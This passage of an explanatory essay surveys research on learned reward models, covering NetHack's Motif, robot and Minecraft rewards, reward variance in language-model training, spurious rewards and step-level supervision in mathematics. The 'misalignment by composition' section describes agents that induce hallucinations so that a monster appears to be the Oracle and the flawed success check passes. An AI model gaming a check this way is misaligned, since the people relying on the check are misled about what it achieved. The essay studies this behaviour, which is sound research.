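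One experiment tested whether such beliefs affect real votes. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, and others watched a video of it crashing. They all then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The researchers recruited 259 people but analysed only 46 per group, and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The study is modest evidence that beliefs about the agent affect votes, though it fits the earlier finding that trainers judge the same step differently depending on the dog's past behaviour.

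In a grid experiment with simulated votes, the agent usually, but not always, scored higher when the evaluator had correct beliefs about how it acted. When the agent acted at random half the time, it scored −7.4 if the evaluator allowed for this and −8.5 if the evaluator expected perfect play. When it acted at random only a tenth of the time, it scored 1.5 if the evaluator allowed for this and 3.1 if the evaluator expected perfect play.

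Other researchers have also moved away from the assumption of optimal play. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) describes how regret-based learning goes wrong when it treats clips from weak policies as if they came from an optimal one. Its method takes account of the policy that produced each clip. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between partial return and regret, in which evaluators can extrapolate from the behaviour they see without needing to know the best policy.

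For anyone collecting votes now, Dandekar and colleagues recommend the simpler precaution of showing evaluators how the current agent behaves, including its failures, before they vote.

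## NetHack: a learned reward beats the game score

The method of Christiano and colleagues does not require a human evaluator. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) had a language model judge events in the computer game NetHack, then trained agents on a reward fitted to those judgments. These agents scored more points than agents trained on the game's score.

In NetHack, a player descends through more than 50 dungeon levels to fetch an amulet, then carries it back to the surface. Each game has a newly generated dungeon, and the monsters get more dangerous further down. Players earn points by killing monsters, collecting gold and reaching new levels. This comparison uses the score as the ground-truth reward, but it is only a rough measure of good play. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) notes that experts can win while deliberately keeping their score low.

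The evaluator was Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta. People have written a lot about NetHack online, and the model could describe the game's aim and rules in detail. An older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, described the game as a first-person shooter.

### From messages to a reward

The method, called Motif, has three stages. The first uses the short messages that NetHack displays on 10–20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" Klissarov and colleagues collected messages from earlier agents' games and made 500,000 pairs. For each pair, Llama 2 wrote a summary of NetHack, analysed both messages, and chose the one that suggested more progress, or neither. The researchers prompted the model to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.

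In the second stage, the researchers fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used, treating each message as a one-step clip. The model's only input is the message, so a given message gets the same reward whether the agent is healthy or nearly dead.

In the third stage, an agent trains on a modified version of this reward, either alone or added to the reward from the game. If r(m) is the fitted reward for message m, and N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game, the agent receives

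reward = r(m) / N(m)³ if r(m) is at least the median, and 0 otherwise.

The median threshold is meant to reduce noise from the model's unreliable judgments, but it also removes nearly all punishment. For example, Llama 2 ranked messages about kicking the agent's pet kitten very low, yet under this formula they earn zero, the same as a dull message.

Dividing by N(m)³ makes the second "The door opens." message worth an eighth as much as the first, and the third a twenty-seventh. An agent that opened and closed a door forever would collect a total of about 1.2 times the first reward (1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + …). Potential-based shaping subtracts reward when the agent retreats, whereas this penalty only shrinks the reward for repetition towards zero. It also gives the reward function memory, which the 2018 Atari reward models lacked when their evaluators tried to encourage exploration.

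### Survival before depth

Klissarov and colleagues ran each condition ten times, so their results are much less likely to be due to chance than those of the Atari experiments with human labels. Agents trained only on the learned reward got higher scores than agents trained only on the game score, and agents trained on both did best. When the researchers gave the score much more weight than the learned reward, performance fell towards that of the agents trained only on the score.

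The other tasks gave a single reward for reaching a particular place. When the goal was the second dungeon level, Motif agents learned quickly but eventually succeeded less often than agents with a standard bonus for unfamiliar observations. For the third and fourth levels, neither that bonus nor the task's own reward produced any successes. Agents trained on the learned reward alone made significant progress, and adding the task's reward improved their results further. In the hardest task, finding a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon, agents trained on both rewards succeeded about 30% of the time, though mostly not in the way the designers intended.

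The score-trained agents did worse because they went down the dungeon too fast. Each new level brought points and gold, but also monsters they were too weak to fight. Agents trained on the learned reward killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer. Agents trained on both rewards first became better fighters and then used that strength to go deeper, which shortened their lives.

As with the A3C agents in Enduro, the learned reward made up for a weakness in the learner, partly by rewarding acts that come before success. The messages Llama 2 preferred most included ones about opening doors, finding hidden passages and pushing boulders out of the way. Klissarov and colleagues compare the learned reward to a value function because it rewards such acts for what they are expected to lead to. Llama 2 sometimes misjudged where an act would lead. In one published example, it preferred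 the message "There is a staircase up here" because a staircase might let the player go deeper, although a staircase up leads back towards the surface.

The formula, as well as Llama 2, may contribute to the agents' caution. When human evaluators punished deaths in Montezuma's Revenge, the agent became passive. But Motif agents face almost no punishment and soon earn nothing from familiar messages, so they have to stay alive and keep moving to collect more reward. The researchers didn't test this explanation separately.

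Llama 2's preferences seem to have affected how the agents treated their pets. Killing the pet earns points, and agents trained on the game score did it in 99% of games. Agents trained on the learned reward did it in 33%, although this figure varied widely between runs.

### Judgment or the repetition penalty?

Without the repetition penalty, Motif failed on the score task, because the reward based on Llama 2's judgments led agents to seek out armour and weapons that their limited set of actions didn't let them use, and they got stuck in endless loops trying. But the penalty alone isn't enough. When Klissarov and colleagues gave every message the same value instead of using Llama 2's judgments, the agents were not competitive with Motif.

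However, a very crude scoring method can do nearly as well as a language model. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) converted each message and a sentence describing the goal into sums of word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing the meanings of words. They rewarded the agent when the two sums were similar. This method matched or nearly matched Motif when used with the repetition penalty, but never succeeded on any of the three tasks tested without it.

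So on these tasks, much of the gain seems to require only the penalty and a rough idea of which messages matter. People supplied part of that idea by mentioning monsters, gold and stairs in the goal sentence, much as the researchers had written the shaping into the instructions for Ant. Llama 2 also contributed knowledge, because Motif still performed well when Klissarov and colleagues removed these hints from its prompt, though it scored significantly higher with them.

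Matching words also fails when the instructions are more complicated. Zheng and colleagues told agents to collect gold but not kill monsters, and then the reverse. Agents rewarded by word matching behaved almost identically in both cases, while agents rewarded using a language model's labels clearly pursued different goals.

It is less clear how good the language model has to be. In the original experiments, larger versions of Llama 2 produced more successful agents. Zheng and colleagues repeated the test with the newer Llama 3.1 and found no significant difference between models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They also did as well by having the model label messages "helpful" or "unhelpful" as by having it compare them, although *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of related methods, argues that comparisons give finer rewards. Agents in these experiments see only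 the early part of the game, where judging messages may be easy. *MaestroMotif* (2024), a follow-up, reports that messages alone didn't give enough context for rewards that teach specific skills.

The claim that the learned reward worked "alone" needs another qualification, because the messages that Llama 2 compared came from agents trained on the score. The score therefore influenced which messages were compared. This probably mattered little, since leaving out messages from games that scored more than 700 points barely reduced performance. Zheng and colleagues also used no earlier games, instead labelling messages as the agent trained, and matched Motif on every task except finding the Oracle.

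### Misalignment by composition

The agents that "found" the Oracle almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, a monster whose corpse causes hallucinations, then killed and ate it. To a hallucinating player, every monster looks like a randomly chosen character. The agents stayed near a monster without attacking it, even if it attacked first, and waited for it to look like the Oracle. The success check only tests whether the neighbouring character appears to be the Oracle, so the agents received the reward.

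Klissarov and colleagues call this misalignment by composition, where combining two rewards produces unacceptable behaviour even though each produces acceptable behaviour alone. Agents trained only on the task's reward never discovered the trick.

The task's reward was faulty from the start, although the name suggests that the combination caused the problem. The reward looked harmless because agents trained on it alone never became good enough at the game to exploit it. Adding the learned reward gave agents the necessary skills. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that more capable methods may uncover exploits that earlier ones missed.

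Potential-based shaping wouldn't have prevented this. If the best policy under a faulty reward is an exploit, good shaping helps the agent learn the exploit sooner.

The outcome also depended on the exact wording of Llama 2's prompt. With a reworded prompt that had nearly the same meaning, agents learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. The two prompts had produced no significant difference on the score task, so a designer who tested them there would not have expected this. When the researchers changed the task so that success didn't count during hallucinations, agents trained on both rewards still sometimes reached the Oracle, but less often than before.

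### Newer evaluators for games and robots

Since 2025, researchers have mostly used models that judge images or video, which removes the need for text messages. Agents trained on these models' rewards still occasionally outperform agents trained on the true reward, usually when the true reward is sparse or is a poor training signal.

The clearest recent success is in the video game Minecraft. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a vision-language model compare pairs of images and fitted two rewards to its choices. One scores the current image, and the other scores the change from an earlier image. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

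| Minecraft task | Learned reward | Hand-written reward for progress | Reward for success only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| Shear a sheep | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Hunt a cow | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Fight a spider | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The learned reward clearly beats the hand-written progress reward only on cow milking. Each figure comes from three runs with five test games each. On six simpler tasks, all three kinds of reward led to perfect success.

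Chen and colleagues also tested an agent that had to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Scoring each change of position worked, but scoring each position failed because no position is closer to the goal than the others. A potential function couldn't have rewarded the clockwise movement either, because its gains and losses cancel over a full lap.

*GoalLadder* (Zakharov and Whiteson, 2025) used a vision-language model to compare images of an agent's progress on simulated robot tasks, and gave the images chess-style ratings. The agent earned reward for getting closer to the top-rated image. With this learned reward, it succeeded about 95% of the time across seven tasks, nearly matching an agent trained on the true reward and clearly beating it on one task.

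*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) compared learned rewards for success with learned rewards for progress. In simulation, robots trained on the progress rewards did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward for success, and much better than those trained on a learned reward for success. On a real robot arm, however, training worked better when a person reported only whether each attempt had succeeded. Trained on those reports, the arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 75% of trials and opened a drawer in 90%, compared with 50% and 80% when trained on the best learned progress reward. There were only 20 trials per task, but the person's reports gave better results on both.

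Those robots had already learned from demonstrations. Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026) found in *RoboStep* that progress scores do far worse when a robot has to learn from scratch. On 75 simulated tasks, robots trained with the tasks' own detailed rewards succeeded 67% of the time on average. With five visual progress models, including the one from Lee and colleagues, success ranged from 4% to 12%. Rewarding only task completion achieved 9%, better than four of the five models.

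Zhang and colleagues blame the way such models usually learn. Many treat elapsed time in a successful demonstration as a measure of progress, so they get little training in recognising a robot that is stuck or going backwards. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by adding many negative examples to the training data.

In their own solution, a language model divides the task into steps and writes a program that rewards progress within each one, using exact positions from the simulator. The vision model only decides when a step is complete. This raised average success to 49%. The method beat the tasks' own rewards on one of the three sets of tasks, by 40% to 31%, and fell well short on the other two.

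Much of that win came from the programs, which supply the detailed reward. Their main term has the same form as potential-based shaping, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply because the term's size is limited and the programs add extra bonuses. Telling the robot which step it was on also helped. In a separate test on some of the tasks, withholding this information cut average success from 68% to 47%. That test used the simulator's data, rather than the vision model, to determine when each step was complete.

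## Language models: a less accurate reward that teaches faster

In games and robot tasks, a learned reward could help by giving credit for steps toward success. A chatbot's training usually has no such steps to credit, because each response counts as one action and gets one score. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on rewards that put a third or more of response pairs in the wrong order. Even so, for a while this could improve a model on the true objective faster than training on that objective directly. They attribute this to how far apart a reward's scores for different responses are.

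### Ranking and spread

The accuracy of a reward is the share of pairs of responses to the same prompt that the reward ranks in the same order as the ground truth. Most tests of reward models measure this. Reward variance is the variance of the reward over responses sampled from the current language model for a given prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two such responses, so it depends on the size of the gaps, whereas accuracy depends only on the order. Variance also depends on the language model, because responses that the model almost never gives have little effect on it.

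Suppose a model answers a prompt in one of three ways, each a third of the time. The ground truth gives the poor answer 0.4, the fair one 0.5 and the good one 0.6. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, which here is its reward minus the average reward. If the model has one adjustable number for each answer, the ground-truth reward at first rises at the rate

rate = Σ π(y)² × A_true(y) × A_train(y),

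where π(y) is the probability of answer y, A_true is its advantage under the ground truth, and A_train is its advantage under the reward used in training.

| Reward used in training | Poor | Fair | Good | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance | Initial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 3 of 3 | 0.0067 | 0.0022 |
| Ground truth with gaps a hundredth as large | 0.499 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 3 of 3 | 0.0000007 | 0.00002 |
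| Misordered but spread out | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.0056 |

The second reward ranks every answer correctly, but its advantages are at most 0.001, so training on it barely changes the model. The third incorrectly ranks the poor answer above the fair one. Training on it still raises the true reward two and a half times as fast as training on the ground truth, because it strongly reinforces the best answer.

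Multiplying the second reward by 100 would fix this example. Real training is harder to fix because the same multiplier applies to every prompt, while a reward can vary much more across responses to some prompts than to others. Training also estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses, and a multiplier increases the noise in that estimate. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling the rewards didn't change the trends.

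Sparse rewards are an extreme case of low variance. A reward that is 1 for success and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. That is 0.25 for a model that succeeds half the time, but only about 0.001 for one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. Crediting progress, as the Enduro evaluators seem to have done, can raise the variance for a beginner, and so can spreading out the scores of finished responses.

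### What low variance does to training

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training however accurate the reward is. For the average ground-truth reward to rise by a chosen amount, training needs at least

time = C × (average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

The factor C depends on the size of the rise, the maximum length of a response, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and how sensitive the network is to changes in its parameters. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. Earlier work had shown that low variance makes the gradient small. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training starts.

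A second theorem shows that, for any starting model, some perfectly accurate reward takes arbitrarily long to produce the chosen rise, while some almost completely inaccurate reward produces it quickly. The inaccurate reward scores one good response highest and ranks nearly all the others in reverse order. With 1,000 possible responses, it would rank at most 0.2% of pairs correctly, but a model trained on it would still learn to give the good response. This takes time at most proportional to 1/p, where p is the model's initial probability of giving that response.

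These are extreme cases, chosen to show that an accurate reward does not guarantee effective training. At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards work well for training and others work badly. The proof covers only a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every response, and it assumes exact gradients.

According to a third theorem, which of two rewards is better can depend on the learner. A reward given only for one particular response teaches a model that sometimes produces that response, but hardly teaches a model that almost never produces it. Singh and colleagues' optimal reward similarly depended on the agent.

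Later work builds on these ideas. *MMR1* (2025) favours training prompts on which a model's rewards vary more. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) classifies reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial. It also finds that when a program can check answers, rewarding partly correct ones can slow learning. Partial credit is a common form of shaping, but this finding is a reason not to assume that it helps.

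### The experiment with Pythia

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues needed a ground truth they could calculate, so they used ArmoRM, a public reward model, in place of human judgment. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model that had already learned to imitate example answers.

They fitted five reward models to comparisons labelled by ArmoRM. Each model used a different mix of comparisons between Pythia's own responses and comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and ranked answers. They also made a flattened version of ArmoRM by dividing its scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which left every ranking intact. They then put all the rewards on a common scale and trained three times with each.

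| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flattened ground truth | 0.111 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learned from Pythia's responses only | 0.630 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Learned from UltraFeedback responses only | 0.314 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

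In the first couple of epochs, which together covered the training prompts once, training on a learned reward could raise the ArmoRM score more than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training, the ArmoRM score levelled off sooner under learned rewards and could fall because of reward hacking. We would expect an early lead followed by a decline from a reward that is easy to learn from but specifies the goal imperfectly.

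The flattened reward is the clearest evidence, because it differs from the ground truth only in the gaps between scores. It ranks responses perfectly, but training on it raised the ArmoRM score much more slowly than training on less accurate learned rewards did.

The comparison between learned rewards and the unflattened ground truth is harder to interpret. The theorem's minimum times for variances of 0.256 and 0.630 differ by only about a third, and training can take longer than the minimum. The choice of scale may also matter. The researchers divided each reward by its standard deviation over 5,000 responses to 500 prompts, which sets the total variance to 1. ArmoRM's variance of 0.256 within prompts therefore means that roughly three quarters of its variation was between prompts, where it can't help a model choose between responses. Fitting a reward model to comparisons within prompts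 does little to make it reproduce that variation, so more of its variation is within prompts, where it is useful.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller Pythia model, they equalized the average variance within prompts instead. The original variance figures still predicted how fast the reward used in training would rise (correlation 0.94), but only weakly predicted the rise in ground-truth reward (0.28).

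Even in the main experiment, variance predicted the rise in ArmoRM score after one epoch less well than an average of variance and accuracy did. The correlation with that rise was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's responses, and 0.94 for the average of the two. Each correlation is based on only a handful of reward functions. In one variation, where the starting model had already learned from UltraFeedback answers, the correlation for variance was only 0.26.

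High variance without accuracy also produced poor results when the researchers tried four public reward models on several language models. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every language model in the main comparison, and training with it raised its own score the most. But it was inaccurate, and the ground-truth reward did not rise correspondingly. For one version of Llama-3.2-1B, the best results came from RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which scores 74.5 on a standard accuracy benchmark. A reward model that scores 90.9 on that benchmark produced worse results for this version but the best results for another version of Llama-3.2-1B.

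### Choosing with a reward and training on it

A reward can improve a model's answers without any training. Best-of-N sampling generates N responses from the model and returns the one with the highest reward. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward is always optimal for this, however small the differences between the scores it gives, because only the ranking of the responses matters.

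In the example with three answers, suppose the model produces two responses and we keep the one with the higher reward. With the nearly flat reward, we keep the better response every time, and the average true reward is 0.544. The misordered reward taught the model much faster, but it is less accurate for choosing between responses. It ranks the poor answer above the fair one, so we keep the poor answer whenever those two come up, and the average true reward is 0.522.

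This suggests a way to test why a learned reward works. Researchers could use each of two imperfect rewards to train a model and to select among its responses. If one reward trains the better model but selects worse responses, its advantage lies in making the objective easier to learn, as the shaping reading predicts. If it does better at both, it probably also specifies the objective more accurately. Comparing a learned reward with the ground truth is less informative, because no reward can select better responses than the measure used to judge them.

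For Enduro, the test would mean taking recordings of one agent's driving and letting two rewards pick the best drives, one reward fitted to human labels and the other to synthetic ones. The game's score would then show which had picked better. Christiano and colleagues don't report a comparison of this kind. (Researchers do select among mathematical solutions with scores for each step.)

A program produced all the labels in the Pythia experiment, and nobody tried to reward progress. If this counts as shaping, it came from the fitting procedure. Razin and colleagues therefore show that a less accurate reward can train a language model more effectively, but not that human evaluators tend to supply such rewards.

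### Gains from random rewards

A model can also improve under a reward unrelated to the goal. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on problems with known answers. They compared the standard reward, which is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with several worse rewards. They measured the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems on which the model initially scored 49.4%.

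| A response earned reward if … | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| its answer was correct | 29.1 |
| its answer matched the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| its answer matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a virtual coin came up heads | 21.4 |
| it presented an answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The reward for wrong answers may still have carried some information, whereas the coin toss carried none. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and that a response had to contain a readable answer to match one.

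Random rewards improved Llama and OLMo models little and sometimes made them worse. Even the Qwen model gained much less on problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition held after the model's training data ended. The ground-truth reward had a clear advantage on these problems, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the improvement to the Qwen model's existing tendency to write Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its answers, and those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 96%. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered a Llama model's score by 22.

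A random reward can strengthen a habit because of a detail in the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of responses to each problem and calculates each response's advantage from the rewards within the group. With random rewards, the average advantage of any response is zero, but a limit on updates still creates a bias. GRPO stops raising or lowering the probability of a token (a word or part of a word) once it has changed by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to hit the upper limit, which is impossible, but it can hit the lower limit at 0.72. The limit therefore blocks some decreases but no increases for such a token, and the model drifts towards what it was already likely to write.

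When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although some runs still improved by chance. They first presented this mechanism as a hypothesis, but in their 2026 revision they give it as the explanation.

Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that the bias from the limit is too small to provide a useful signal, and reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Reasoning or Memorization* (2025) attributes Qwen's gains to leaked test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, while a Llama model could do so in 3.8%. The same paper found that only accurate rewards produced steady improvement on newly generated arithmetic problems. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise describes training that switches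 the model from reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

The size of the gain is also in doubt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that a model trained this way should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. That is a demanding standard for this Qwen model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the researchers behind the original result, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. The random reward may have done little more than make up for an unsuitable prompt.

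The choice of training problems matters too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math, trained with random rewards on general chat prompts, barely improved on one set of mathematics problems and got worse on another. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, leaves the cause open because the studies used different prompts, limits and models.

Whichever explanation is right, a higher score after training doesn't show that the reward carried information about the goal. The algorithm may only have strengthened something the model could already do. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends including random and other spurious rewards as controls.

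The Pythia result is less exposed to this problem because its main experiments used RLOO, a simpler algorithm than GRPO. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that with random rewards, performance stays flat under RLOO but can drift considerably in either direction under GRPO. Christiano and colleagues report no random-reward run for Enduro. For NetHack, the agents trained with the same value for every message serve as a rough control, and Motif outperformed them.

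## Mathematics: human labels on each step

A written solution to a mathematics problem has steps that people can judge separately. Suppose a shop has sold 16 of its 64 loaves, and a language model has to work out what fraction that is. It writes:

1. The shop sold 16/64 of its loaves.
2. Crossing out the 6 in both numbers leaves 1/4.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but the second step isn't a valid way to simplify a fraction. It would turn 26/66 into 2/6 instead of 13/33.

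Outcome supervision is feedback on the final result only, so this solution gets one label, "correct". Process supervision is feedback on each intermediate step, so the first step gets "correct" and the second "incorrect". Training on the outcome label would encourage the model to cross out digits again.

Step labels could therefore help by specifying that the reasoning should be sound, which the answer leaves out. They could also work as shaping, by showing where a solution went wrong instead of only that it did.

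### Similar answers, fewer bad steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It measured final-answer error, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems where people found at least one wrong step.

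The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem. The researchers then chose one, either by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model's scores.

| How the model learned | How the researchers chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
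| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated human solutions | Step-trained reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Rewarded by an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

Models that imitated human solutions made far fewer reasoning errors than models rewarded for right answers, although their final-answer error was only one or two points lower. But imitating a solution is different from learning from someone's judgment of each step. The effect of those judgments alone is the difference between the fourth and fifth rows, which is small.

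Step judgments may have added little because the outcome-trained reward model had already learned to check steps. After each step, it predicted whether the final answer would be right. These predictions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels used to train the model only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where bad steps can lead to highly rated results more often.

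The trace errors are also uncertain, because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed about which contained a mistake. For the model in the third row, trace error is 2.1% if both raters must mark an error and 22.8% if one is enough. The difference between 4.4% and 3.5% is therefore not meaningful.

In the last row, a learned reward again worked better than the ground-truth reward, which here is whether the answer is correct. The model trained on a reward fitted to answer labels had a lower final-answer error than the model trained directly on answer correctness, and less than half the trace error. Apart from five worked examples in the prompt, neither model learned from human solutions or step labels, so the gain came from fitting the reward, as it did with synthetic labels on the robot tasks.

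The researchers suggest that the reward model gives higher scores to right answers reached through valid reasoning. It would probably score the loaf solution below a valid one, whereas an answer check scores them the same. However, the answer-trained model learned from all of its own solutions with right answers, while the other learned only from the highest-scoring of its 96. This stricter selection could explain part of the improvement.

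### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems, from a collection called MATH, and many more labels. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions written by a version of GPT-4. The researchers then trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, to predict those labels.

A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give 0.82, but if one of them drops to 0.3, the score falls to 0.25. Multiplying also slightly penalises long solutions, since twenty steps at 0.98 give 0.67.

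For each of 500 test problems, GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions, and each method had to pick one. Lightman and colleagues report these success rates:

| Method of choosing | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Step-trained reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome-trained reward model | 72.4% |
| Most common answer | 69.6% |

The step-trained model's lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-trained model did slightly worse with more solutions, because a larger set was more likely to include a wrong one that it rated highly. The step-trained model also led on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, 72.9% to 63.8%.

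OpenAI's researchers used the rewards for each step only to choose among a model's solutions. They never trained that model on the rewards, although the announcement of this work, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), describes training a model "by rewarding each correct step of reasoning". Razin and colleagues showed that choosing among solutions depends on how well a reward ranks them, not on how easy it is to learn from. The result is therefore evidence that step labels produce a reward model that evaluates solutions more accurately, but not that they produce a reward from which a model learns to solve problems faster.

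The step labels may still have made learning easier for the reward model itself. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling one more attempt as wrong provides little information, while a step label identifies where the error is. Lightman and colleagues believe this explains their result.

### A fairer comparison

The 78.2% and 72.4% come from reward models trained on very different data. The outcome-trained model had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, over ten times as many as the step-trained model. The researchers chose the step-trained model's data more carefully, mostly showing labellers wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly, so each label was likely to correct a mistake. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached a right answer, so the set was unsuitable for training the outcome model.

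Answer checking also gives the outcome model some wrong labels, because it marks solutions like the one about the loaves as fully correct. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of step labels with the effects of data selection and mislabelled solutions.

To separate these effects, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with the large step-trained model as the labeller. They trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions with three kinds of labels:

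- the large model's judgment of each step, up to the first error
- a single label for the solution, "correct" only if the large model accepted every step
- a single label from checking the final answer.

The first two kinds of label come from the same judge, so they differ only in whether the small model learns where the error is. Step labels worked clearly better than single labels at every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, averaged over three training runs. The large model's single label also worked better than answer checking, presumably because the large model rejected right answers reached by bad reasoning.

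This is good evidence that locating the error helps, though the labels came from a model rather than people. It also helps reconcile the two studies, because step and outcome supervision performed about equally when there were few step labels and many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions.

Labellers stopped at the first error, partly to keep the comparison between outcome and process supervision simple. If a solution is entirely correct, an outcome label and a set of step labels give the same information, provided the outcome label reflects the reasoning. If a ten-step solution fails at step four, both show that it contains an error, but only the step labels show that the first error is at step four. Labels on later steps would have given process supervision a further advantage.

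Stopping at the first mistake also keeps the work similar to judging the whole solution, because without an answer to check, a person has to read up to the first mistake anyway to know that the solution is wrong. It also avoids having to decide whether a later step counts as correct if it follows logically from a false one. Uesato and colleagues settled this by marking every step after the first major mistake as incorrect.

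### Correctness, progress and what a smart person would try

Whether the labels count as shaping depends on what the labellers had to judge. OpenAI gave them three main ratings. A neutral step was correct, reasonable, appropriate in context and easy to verify. A positive step also made progress towards the solution. Any other step was negative.

The full instructions also allowed labellers to give a step the top rating if a smart person might reasonably try it, even if it led nowhere, because OpenAI wanted the model to learn to recover from false starts. The labellers therefore judged correctness, progress and good problem-solving together. *VersaPRM* (2025), which trains a step checker on synthetic solutions from several fields, uses nearly the same criteria.

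The progress criterion is a clear case of shaping. The instructions give the example of finding the last digit of 2 to the power of 10,000. A solver might begin by listing 2, 4, 8, 16. The first few powers earn the top rating because they help reveal a pattern. Somewhere between the sixth and tenth, labellers should switch to neutral because the solver is now stalling. The reward for repeated messages in NetHack shrank similarly.

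However, Lightman and colleagues removed most of this shaping when they calculated the scores, by counting neutral steps as positive. When they scored each solution by the product of its step scores, this solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 77.4% when they counted neutral steps as negative, a difference of four problems. When they used the lowest step score instead, the order reversed, with 77.6% for counting neutral steps as positive and 77.8% for counting them as negative. Credit for progress made no clear difference here, which isn't surprising, since every solution had already reached an answer. It would matter more when a model hasn't yet reached an answer.

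The score therefore worked mainly as a specification that defined a good solution as one with no bad steps. Labellers were supposed to reject false steps, but also steps that needed pencil and paper to check, obvious dead ends and reasoning that went in circles. A correct leap that a mathematician would accept could be rejected if the solution didn't explain it well enough.

In an early phase of data collection, labellers rated several possible next steps, and the solution continued from a positive one, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Labellers approved steps that made little progress, and solutions often got stuck in endless sequences of reasonable remarks. Nothing was maximising reward, but the result resembles the dog that earned praise for pacing along the path without entering the house. For later data, the researchers generated complete solutions in advance.

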